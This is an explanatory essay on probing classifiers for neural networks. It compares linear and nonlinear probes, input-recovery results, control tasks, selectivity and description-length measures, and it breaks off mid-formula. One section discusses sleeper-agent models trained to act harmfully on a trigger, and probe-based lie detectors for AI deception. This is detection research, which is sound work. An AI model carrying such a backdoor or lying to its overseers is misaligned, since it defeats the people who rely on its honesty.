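# When only a nonlinear probe can decode it, does the model actually know it?

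## What is a probe, and what could it mean to say that a model knows something?

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict some property from a neural network's internal state. For example, a probe might use a language model's internal state to predict a word's part of speech, a review's sentiment, or whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training set, the internal state carries enough information to recover the property. People often go further and say that the network has learned the property, or knows it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, points out that this step is weaker than it looks, and that the literature uses words such as "readability" and "usability" for what a probe finds, often without defining them.

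The step from decoding a property to saying that the model knows it is hardest to justify when a simple probe fails and a more powerful one succeeds. The network may represent the property in a form too complicated for the simple probe to decode, or the powerful probe may have computed the property itself.

### How researchers build and score a probe

A neural network transforms its input through a sequence of layers. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. This list is the activation, a vector x with coordinates x₁ to x_d, where d may be in the thousands. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, using weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The final layer uses the last activation to predict the next token.

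To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples, record the activation at a chosen layer and token position, and fit the probe to predict the labels from the recorded vectors. Because this leaves the model unchanged, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Unlike a thermometer, a probe has its own parameters learned from data, and most disputes about probing stem from this difference.

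A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + c

The weights w and the constant c are what training adjusts. A nonlinear probe can combine coordinates, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. The commonest kind is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is itself a small neural network. With one hidden layer it computes

score(x) = v · ReLU(Wx + u) + c

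Here W is a matrix that forms several weighted sums at once, u and c are constants, and v weights the results. ReLU(z) returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Without ReLU, the expression would reduce to a single weighted sum.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how this works in a commercial system. Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Google's Gemini models. They take activations from a middle layer, score the tokens of a prompt, combine those scores into one, and raise a flag when the result passes a threshold. Earlier probes often averaged over the tokens, but a short harmful passage may barely change the average of a long prompt, so Kramár and colleagues' own designs take the highest score over single tokens or short stretches of text. Running a probe takes little extra compute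 because the model has already computed the activations to answer the prompt. The researchers train on one set of prompts, choose the threshold on a second and measure errors on a third, with no prompt in more than one set, so that a probe can't score well just by memorising its training examples.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of a probe's success that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

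*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of knowledge on much the same idea. A model knows the answer to a question to the extent that some scoring method, drawing on the model, ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones. The method may be external, using only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, or internal, using its activations. The paper uses the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where the internal method ranks answers better than any external one. It tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, with a linear probe as the internal scorer, and the probe outperformed the external methods by an average relative gap of 40%. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

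The definition is precise enough to measure, and it makes knowledge relative to a scorer. The scorer must not have been trained on the fact being tested, but it can be arbitrarily complex. This causes little trouble when the scorer is a linear probe. But a scorer large enough to do its own reasoning might rank the answers correctly by computing a step that the model never did, and even a very small nonlinear probe can compute such a step.

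### A worked example: do two values agree?

Suppose an activation holds two numbers, a and b. Each is +1 or −1, and the four combinations are equally common. The label is "yes" when a and b agree and "no" when they differ. Computer scientists call the opposite label, "yes" when they differ, exclusive or (XOR). Neither number helps predict the label by itself, because the label is "yes" half the time whether that number is +1 or −1.

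| a | b | Do they agree? | a + b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(−a − b) | Sum of the two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No linear threshold gets all four cases right. Suppose the score w₁a + w₂b + c were positive in both "yes" cases and zero or negative in both "no" cases. Adding the scores of the two "yes" cases cancels the a and b terms and leaves 2c, so c must be positive. Adding the scores of the two "no" cases also leaves 2c, so c must be zero or negative, which is a contradiction. A linear threshold can get three of the four cases right. For example, the rule "say yes when a + b − 1 is positive" fails only on (−1, −1).

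Linear probes do even worse when judged by AUROC. Reversing the signs of both a and b leaves the label unchanged but reflects the score about c. The scores within each class are therefore symmetric around c, so a "yes" case outscores a "no" case exactly as often as the reverse, which gives every linear score an AUROC of 0.5. Because of the same symmetry, the best linear probe for this problem has both weights at zero under the usual training objective, which penalises a probe for giving the correct label a low probability.

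An MLP probe with two hidden units can compute the nonlinear score ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b), which equals 2 when the values agree and 0 when they differ, so a threshold at 1 decodes the label without error. Multiplying a by b would also work.

Lee and Kondor (2026) ran this example as an experiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They embedded a and b randomly in a 64-dimensional space, so that no single coordinate held either value, and trained probes on the result. A linear probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501. A quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates together, reached 1.000.

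### Who made the comparison?

Now suppose that the model that produced a and b never compares them, at this layer or any later one. The probe still decodes their agreement perfectly, but the model supplied only a and b, and the probe's two hidden units made the comparison.

Lee and Kondor also give an example from real language models. They used three models from the Pythia family, with 70 to 410 million parameters, and tested whether probes could detect if a subject and a verb agree in number. They first trained linear probes on single tokens, then trained a second probe on the combined scores for a subject and a verb. When the second probe was linear, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.76. (A linear probe can score above 0.5 when the four combinations of singular and plural are not equally common.) When the second probe could multiply one weighted sum by another, its AUROC rose to between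 0.90 and 0.96. To keep the probe from exploiting clues about which sentence a word came from, Lee and Kondor paired subjects with verbs from other sentences. The model had therefore never processed the two words of a pair together, so the probe, not the model, must have computed whether they agreed.

Cases like this support the intuition that the probe, rather than the model, computed the answer. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks that model atoms and materials, gives a stronger example. It subtracted from the activations everything about chemical composition that a linear method could find, then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear probe explained none of the variation, but gradient boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, explained 68% to 95% of it by piecing the mass together from nonlinear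 traces that the subtraction had left. The study calls this inflation and recommends linear probes. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) extend the worry to an extreme case, a language model trained to write captions from the output of a frozen image encoder. The language model is formally a probe of the encoder, but few people would credit the encoder with the captions.

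The opposing intuition is that a model has information if its next layer could decode it. Networks are nonlinear, as Davies and Khakzar also note, and only the final layer has to produce results that a linear classifier can use. An ordinary transformer layer, the building block of current language models, contains an MLP much like the probe above, with thousands of hidden units where the toy problem needs two. If the next layer can read a and b, it could compare them with very little computation, and it seems arbitrary to say that the model lacks information it could use immediately. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) bases a rule for choosing probes on this intuition. The rule is that a probe meant to measure how much a component of a model could extract from an activation should have exactly the same architecture as that component.

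Their own experiment also shows a limit of the rule, since the probe measures only what a component could do, not what it does. The probe was an attention head, the component through which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Pimentel and colleagues trained it to recover the grammatical structure of English sentences from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and it extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about that structure. But none of BERT's own attention heads computed weights that closely resembled the structure. Pimentel and colleagues leave open whether the heads use the information in some distributed way.

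Each intuition is right about some models, but a probe can't show which ones. Suppose two networks have identical activations (a, b) at one layer. In one network, the next layer compares the two values and acts on the result, while in the other, nothing compares them. A probe at that layer receives the same vectors from both networks, so it gives the same result for both.

### Present, accessible, used, believed

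Much of the disagreement eases once "the model knows it" gives way to four narrower claims.

A property is *present* in an activation if some reader, however complex, can recover it. It is *accessible* if a simple reader, usually a linear probe, can recover it. In the toy example, agreement is present but not linearly accessible. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the raw code of an image file. The code contains more information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Their measurements show that networks can make information more linearly accessible. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe misclassified 99% of validation images from the raw input and 31% from the deepest layer tested, even though later layers cannot contain any information about the image that was missing from the input.

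Making a property accessible to a linear decoder takes more neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if only k features are active at a time, the number of neurons needed grows roughly in proportion to k when the decoder may be nonlinear, and nearly as k² when it must be linear. How far real models use the extra neurons this requires is an empirical question. The answer bears on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds several inconsistent versions of that claim.

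A property is *used* if the model's later computation depends on it. A property can be accessible but unused. Suppose the toy activation had a third coordinate, equal to the product ab. A linear probe could read agreement perfectly from that coordinate alone, but if every later weight that touches the coordinate were zero, erasing it would change nothing in the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Such information can arise as a by-product. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy network for computing whether pairs of inputs are both on, found that the XOR of two inputs was also linearly readable, though reading it required considerably larger weights than reading a single input. Information can also become accessible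 without learning. In a digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights, Alain and Bengio saw the error of their linear probes fall from 8% to 2% over the layers.

The toy example also shows that a model can use a property that is not linearly accessible at a given layer, so a linear probe's failure there does not prove that the model ignores the property. If the next layer contains the two ReLU units, the model uses the agreement of a and b even though a linear probe one layer earlier finds nothing. An intervention gives better evidence, in which we change a in the middle of the computation and check whether the output changes as predicted.

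Finally, a property is *believed* if it plays the role in the model that a belief plays in an agent. Suppose the toy model compares a with b only to choose between a full stop and an exclamation mark. When asked whether the two values agree, it answers at random, and none of its other answers reflects the comparison. The model uses the information, since changing the value of a changes the punctuation, but it would be odd to say that the model believes the values agree. Philosophers disagree about what more a belief requires, but most would want the information to guide behaviour in more than one narrow setting.

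### What a lie detector has to establish

The weaker claims are enough for many purposes. Barez and colleagues discuss an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave harmfully only when a trigger appears. A linear detector, built from a model's activations on simple questions about whether it was doing something dangerous, separated triggered from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a detector needs a signal that correlates with the danger, and it can work whether or not the model uses that signal.

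In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss the common definition of a lie as a statement that the model itself believes to be false, and they stress that lying differs from error and hallucination. They argue that labelling something strategic deception means making claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which current methods may be unable to settle.

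The definition of a lie has the same structure as the toy problem. Let a stand for whether the model believes a statement and b for whether it asserts it. The model lies when a and b differ, and a nonlinear probe may detect the mismatch when a linear one cannot. Lee and Kondor tested probes on a safety label with this structure. A response is labeled faulty if the model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Given two scores, one for the risk in the prompt and one for refusal in the response, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.906, and a probe that could multiply the scores reached 0.976.

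If the probe only compares a with b, the detector can be right even when the model has no internal signal that means "I am lying", provided that a really is the model's belief. The detector can go wrong when the probe also supplies a. Suppose a model has absorbed a popular misconception and repeats it sincerely. A powerful probe trained on statements labelled true and false may classify the statement as false from its subject matter, detect that the model asserts it, and report a lie. The statement is false, but the model isn't lying, because it believes what it says. A test set would not reveal this error if the model had reason to disbelieve every falsehood in it.

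## Why can a powerful probe succeed even when the model has worked nothing out?

The lie detector that flagged a sincere misconception needed only an activation that identified the statement. With enough parameters and training data, a probe can learn for itself to predict whether a statement is true from what it asserts. More generally, information theory shows that if an activation identifies the input, an unlimited probe can recover anything the input determines, whether or not the model has computed it.

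### The data-processing argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out the argument for language models. Let S be the input text, R the activation that the model computes from it, and T the label that a probe should predict. The entropy H(T) measures uncertainty about the label in bits. It is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question with even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. The mutual information between label and activation is the amount of uncertainty that the activation removes:

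I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T | R) is the average uncertainty about T that remains once R is known. In the earlier example, where the label was whether two values a and b agree, H(T) is 1 bit. Knowing a alone leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit, while knowing both values reduces it to zero. The formula doesn't measure the work of comparing them.

The argument then takes two steps. First, the model computes R from S, so anyone who has S could compute R too, and R can't reveal anything about T that S does not. This is the data-processing inequality, I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). Second, suppose that no two inputs produce the same activation. Then R determines S, the same inequality holds in the other direction, and the two quantities must be equal:

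I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The equation holds for any layer that keeps inputs distinct, regardless of what the model has learned. This includes a layer of an untrained network with random weights. An unlimited probe would extract the same amount of information from every such layer, and that amount depends only on the text and the task.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that if a mathematical problem has exactly one answer, the question leaves zero entropy about the answer. In this sense, an activation that identifies a 300-digit number also contains the number's prime factors. The argument also applies to facts about the model itself. The later layers compute the model's most probable next token from the first layer's activations, so those activations already contain it, and a probe that included a copy of the remaining layers could decode it.

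An encrypted letter shows why this sense of "contains" is so weak. Suppose a courier carries a page of English enciphered with a 128-bit key. Almost certainly, only one key turns the page into sensible English, so the ciphertext almost completely determines the message, even though nobody has time to try every key. If a codebreaker deciphers the page, the message must have been there, but that doesn't mean the courier had read it. An unlimited probe is like the codebreaker, and its training labels give it part of the solution to thousands of earlier letters.

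### Do real models keep the whole input?

The argument so far assumes that different inputs give different activations. Pimentel and colleagues assumed this for BERT because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved it for decoder-only transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). Most current language models are of this type, in which each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. For any two different prompts, the distance between their last-token activations varies smoothly with the model's weights, in a way that makes it either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights separates the two prompts. Randomly chosen initial weights have zero probability of falling in the thin set, and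 the researchers proved that ordinary gradient training does not move them into it.

Nikolaou and colleagues also checked 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, for collisions, where two different prompts produce the same activation. They found none in any model or layer they tested. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at every position. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the activation. On the small version of GPT-2, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long.

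How much of a prompt a reader recovers depends heavily on how thoroughly it searches. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on the same model and recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, or 97.5% with more search steps and a longer list of candidate tokens. Recovery is much harder from the last token's activation alone. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained a decoder to do this and recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token passages and a smaller share of longer ones, although the gist survived better. By the theorem, the last activation identifies the whole passage, including the tokens that the decoder missed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token, so someone who saw only those probabilities,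 at full precision, could in principle recover the complete prompt.

The theorem concerns real numbers, but computers round. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that, under certain conditions, two sequences that differ only by one extra repetition of the last token have final activations that get ever closer as the sequences grow longer. In Gemma 7B, an open model, strings of about 50 repeated digits brought the difference close to the limit of machine precision, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept the activations apart. Both results can hold because activations that differ as real numbers can still round to the same stored value. On more ordinary text, activations seem to stay far enough apart to survive rounding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full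 precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The activations did get closer together as prompts got longer. *TIDE* (2026) also found pairs of tokens, especially numbers, that could replace each other in a sentence and barely change the activation through most of a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

The premise can also fail because of the position the probe is applied to. In a decoder-only model, the activation at the first word of "love is blind" is the same whatever comes next, so a probe at that position can't use the rest of the sentence to tell whether "love" is a noun or a verb. Later positions can hold the missing context, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. Averaging activations over tokens, or reducing them to a few dimensions, can discard more information.

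When a layer loses information, we learn something about it from a successful probe. A layer that kept only the sum a + b would lose which value was which but still keep whether they agree. If it kept only a, no probe could recover whether a and b agree. But for ordinary prompts at the usual precision, a language model's last-token activation is close to lossless, so we are almost guaranteed to find that a property is present there.

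### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel and colleagues drew a conclusion that went against the usual preference for simple probes: researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. The reason is how a probe measures information. It assigns a probability to each possible label, and its cross-entropy, written H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. This can never be smaller than the true H(T | R), so

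I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the activation, and a better probe gives a tighter one. In the agreement example, the best linear probe gives both labels a probability of one half in every case. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, so it yields an estimate of 0 bits of information about agreement, when the activation actually holds 1 bit. The small MLP yields the correct estimate, so choosing the linear probe out of caution would mean missing all of the information.

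Even powerful probes can miss a good deal of the information in a model's activations. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about parts of speech in 11 languages, training 50 deep MLPs for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared the results with estimates for fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They assumed that BERT's activation identifies the word, which means it must carry at least as much information about part of speech as the fixed vector. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the languages, so the probes must have missed some of that information, and a more restricted probe could have missed even more.

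For some purposes, the best available probe is clearly the right one. Companies sometimes run part of a model on a user's device and send the activations to a server for the rest of the computation, assuming that nobody can read the user's text from them. A linear probe's failure to recover the text would not justify that assumption, because another method might succeed, and the inversion experiments show that a determined reader can recover it.

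Pimentel and colleagues also say it is a false dichotomy to ask whether a probe has found linguistic structure in the activations or merely learned the task, because mutual information does not distinguish between the two.

### Why presence is weak evidence about the model

All of this correctly answers the question of how much information an activation contains. But for a lossless layer, the theorem answers that question before anyone trains a probe. In English, part-of-speech labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's activations contain at least 3.38 bits about the labels. If the activations are lossless, they contain as much information about the labels as the sentence itself does. The experiment then measures how close the probe came to that limit, given its architecture and training data.

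Evidence that a model has learned something should distinguish it from a model that hasn't. The presence of the information doesn't do this, because a good enough probe would also find it in an untrained network. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". But if the information is never missing, finding it can't distinguish one model from another.

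Pimentel and colleagues accepted this consequence in a section titled "You Know Nothing, BERT". They wrote that a perfect probe would give insight into language but not into the representations, and urged the field to measure how easily information can be extracted instead. In their 2022 paper on matching a probe to a model component, Pimentel and colleagues wrote that probing makes sense only if the probe is constrained in some way. Mao and colleagues draw the same distinction between information and ease of extraction when they discuss training. Training may add no information about the answer to a maths problem, because the question already determines the answer, but it can make the answer much easier to compute from the activations.

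The most powerful probe is therefore the right tool for showing that information is gone, but its success is poor evidence that the model worked something out. To show that, researchers have to specify which kinds of probe count or compare the probe's success with a baseline. Usable information tries to do the first, and selectivity the second.

### Nonlinear probes after linear erasure

Researchers sometimes try to avoid the problem by removing a property from the activations and then probing what remains. Most erasure methods are linear, so the choice of the second probe matters a great deal. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, mentioned earlier, used this approach to separate what a molecule is made of from how its atoms are arranged. It described each of 2,000 molecules by the fractions of five elements and the number of atoms, used linear regression to predict the activations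 from those six numbers, and subtracted the prediction.

From the remainder, as already noted, boosted trees could predict most of the variation in average atomic mass, while ridge regression, a linear method, could predict none of it. (Its R² was about −0.003, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

An invented example shows how both results can be right. Suppose a measure of composition, z, takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, and the activation is a single number, z³. The best linear prediction of z³ from z is 8.2z.

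| z | Activation z³ | Linear prediction 8.2z | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −27 | −24.6 | −2.4 |
| −1 | −1 | −8.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 8.2 | −7.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 24.6 | 2.4 |

The last column has zero correlation with z, so a linear probe cannot predict z from it. But because its four values are all different, a decision tree with three thresholds recovers z perfectly. The subtraction removed the linear part of the relation between activation and composition but left the nonlinear part.

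The near-zero ridge score is thus weaker evidence of removal than it looks. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions, so a linear probe is almost certain to fail once everything linear in those fractions has been subtracted. The trees' scores are accurate as a measure of whether information about composition is present, since the remainder still contained it. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* describes these scores as inflated because the remainder should hold no signal about composition, but they would be inflated only if someone took them as a measure of geometry, which the remainder was supposed to isolate.

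The paper itself comes close to making that mistake. One of its targets is the HOMO-LUMO gap, an electronic property of molecules that depends on both composition and geometry. For the model ANI-2x, a linear probe on the remainder explained 0.331 of the variation in this gap, and an MLP explained 0.784. The paper takes the difference as a sign of rich geometric information in a nonlinear form. But a linear fit on composition alone explains 0.389 of the variation, so by the paper's own reckoning at most 0.611 was left for anything else. The MLP explained more than that, so some of its score must have come from composition that it had rebuilt.

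Even a perfect linear eraser protects only against linear probes, so using a better one would not help. Suppose researchers erase the linear trace of a statement's topic from a language model's activations, and an MLP can still decode the topic. This shows that the erasure was incomplete. If the MLP instead decodes whether the statement is true, the result is ambiguous. The activations may carry a separate signal for truth, or the MLP may have reconstructed the topic and learned which topics tend to come with false statements.

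## Can controls tell reading from learning?

Accuracy alone cannot show whether the MLP that decoded truth after erasure read a truth signal or relied on the topic. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed separating the two by training the same probe on random labels, which the model cannot have represented, and measuring its accuracy.

### A task that only the probe can learn

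Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. To build the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, using the same tag frequencies as the real data. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so if "run" draws "adjective", it is labelled an adjective everywhere. A probe can do well only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising its tag. One word's tag gives no clue to another's, so the probe can only guess on words missing from the training data.

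Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of the language model ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
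| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags. It also learned most of the random tags, so its small advantage may come from its greater capacity. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real tags but lowered it by 12 points on the random tags. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also raised selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity at the time, but it did not raise the MLP's selectivity.

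In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "the dog barked". For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying coordinates of one by coordinates of the other, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its results table lists that figure for a version trained with dropout.) An MLP with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control than on the real task, 93.0% against 92.3%. But a two-layer MLP tuned for selectivity was more accurate than the equivalent bilinear probe, 92.8% against 91.0%, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information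 about sentence structure.

### What selectivity misses

A control task that gives each word a random tag tests only whether a probe can memorise word identities. It doesn't test whether the probe can learn to combine features, as Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe may have done. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They suspect that the MLP combined separate markers for plurals and proper nouns.

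Lee and Kondor's probe for subject-verb agreement, which had to compare the two words itself, is a clearer case. Its AUROC was only 0.012 to 0.029 higher on training data than on test data, so it can't have memorised much. It would probably have done badly on random labels, which would have given it high selectivity. High selectivity is therefore good evidence against memorising, but it doesn't show whether the model or the probe combined the features.

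Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, but not that it did. The linear probe's 97.2% accuracy shows that most part-of-speech tags are linearly accessible in ELMo, and the large MLP could have used the same signal even if it was also able to memorise labels.

Another problem is that control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) replaced the external probe with a trained prompt. They put 200 adjustable vectors in front of each sentence and trained only those vectors, so that GPT-2 itself would output the right tag. They compared this prompting probe with a linear probe and an MLP, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights.

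| Probe | Trained, real tags (%) | Trained, random tags (%) | Untrained, real tags (%) | Untrained, random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Judged by selectivity on the trained model, prompting is the worst of the three, at 19.80 points against 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for the linear probe. Judged by the untrained network, it is the best, because there it barely beats always guessing the commonest tag, which scores 12.58%. If control accuracy measured only the probe's own ability, resetting the network would not have cut it from 74.48% to 7.66%. A trained network evidently makes words easier to identify, which helps with random tags too. (The comparison between the MLP and the linear probe is less clean, since the MLP read a mixture of all layers and the linear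 probe only the last.)

These opposite rankings are surprising in light of a result by Zhu and Rudzicz. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), they concluded that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, provided the control really is random. A short calculation shows why this should be nearly true. A probe's cross-entropy on the real labels T is the uncertainty that remains given the activation R, plus the probe's own shortfall e:

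H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + e

Suppose we replace the labels with random ones that have the same frequencies and no relation to R. All the uncertainty then remains, and the cross-entropy becomes H(T) + e₁. If we instead keep the labels and replace the activations with noise, it becomes H(T) + e₂. Subtracting the real cross-entropy from each gives

random labels: I(T; R) + e₁ − e

random activations: I(T; R) + e₂ − e

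The two controls differ only in how far the probe falls short on two tasks where there is nothing to find.

Hewitt and Liang's control does not meet the condition, though. They assign each word a fixed random tag, so an activation that identifies the word also determines its tag. The probe's score therefore depends on how easily it can learn the mapping from activations to tags. This would explain why Li and colleagues got one ranking from random tags and the opposite ranking from an untrained network.

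### Baselines from untrained networks

Researchers have also long used controls that replace the activations. Pimentel and colleagues use what they call a control function to turn each activation into something less informative, such as a fixed vector for the word, and then measure how much information about the label is lost. Researchers more often run the probe on an untrained network.

A probe's accuracy on an untrained network depends heavily on how much of the network is untrained. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and used an untrained network to combine them across the sentence. An MLP probe reached 97.1% on that network and 97.0% on ELMo's own second layer, so by accuracy alone ELMo's training on context had added nothing. But the MLP's selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo, and a linear probe's was 20.6 and 31.4, which suggests that probes on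 the untrained network relied more on recognising words. Li and colleagues reset everything, including the word vectors, and their MLP's accuracy fell to 47.89%. The amount of training data matters as well. Hewitt and Liang cite Zhang and Bowman, who found that trained and untrained networks gave almost the same tagging accuracy until they trained the probe on fewer examples, at which point the trained networks did clearly better.

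A gap in probe accuracy between trained and untrained networks shows that training made the property easier for that probe to decode, but not that the model computes it. In the earlier example of two values a and b, training might make each value easier to decode without the model ever comparing them. A nonlinear probe for whether they agree would still improve.

Mao and colleagues use no labels at all. They train the language model itself by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, but they assign the rewards at random. The rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the model cannot have learned the task from them. One checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 scored 20.5% on held-out arithmetic problems before this training and 68.5% after the best of 32 runs. The best run overstates the typical effect, and identifying it requires knowing the answers.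 In a related experiment, the average gain ranged from 0.6 to 13.7 points. The method also changes the model's weights, so it measures what a model can readily be made to do rather than what one of its activations contains.

### Counting the cost of decoding

Instead of adding a second task, some researchers build the probe's effort into the score. Voita and Titov do this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels, the first t₁ of them cost log₂ K bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

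L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1 | activations)

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label that the probe predicts confidently and correctly costs almost nothing. A second version of the method adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of its remaining errors. Either way, a probe that needs many examples or finely tuned weights gets a worse score, even if its final accuracy is perfect.

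Suppose a text has 100,000 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, with a yes-or-no label on each. Sending the labels directly takes 100,000 bits. If a coin flip set the label for each vocabulary word, no code can average fewer than 10,000 bits, because the receiver has to learn the outcome of all 10,000 flips. If the label instead follows the sign of one strong direction in the activations, a linear probe might learn the rule from a few hundred labels and send the rest with almost no additional bits. Probes end up close to 100% accurate in both cases, but the description of the random labels is many times longer. Voita and Titov argue that measuring description length removes the need to tune a probe with control tasks.

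Usable information is a second approach, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019. It fixes in advance a family V of allowed probes, and measures how much the best of them can reduce uncertainty about the label:

H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(T | R) over all probes f in V

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T) is the cross-entropy of the best probe in V that sees no activation. If V contains every possible probe, I_V is ordinary mutual information. When T is whether a and b agree, I_V is 0 bits if V contains only linear probes and 1 bit if it contains MLPs with two hidden units. The linear probe's 0 bits, which the previous section treated as a poor estimate of the information present, correctly measures what linear probes can use.

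Computation may put a property into a form that probes in V can decode, so usable information can increase from one layer to the next even though ordinary information cannot. But the measure provides no basis for choosing V, and most of the dispute over nonlinear probes is about that choice.

In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel and a different group of colleagues avoided choosing a single probe. They trained many, plotted accuracy against complexity, and kept those that no other probe beat on both. Their summary score is the area under the resulting curve,

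area = ∫ A(c) dc

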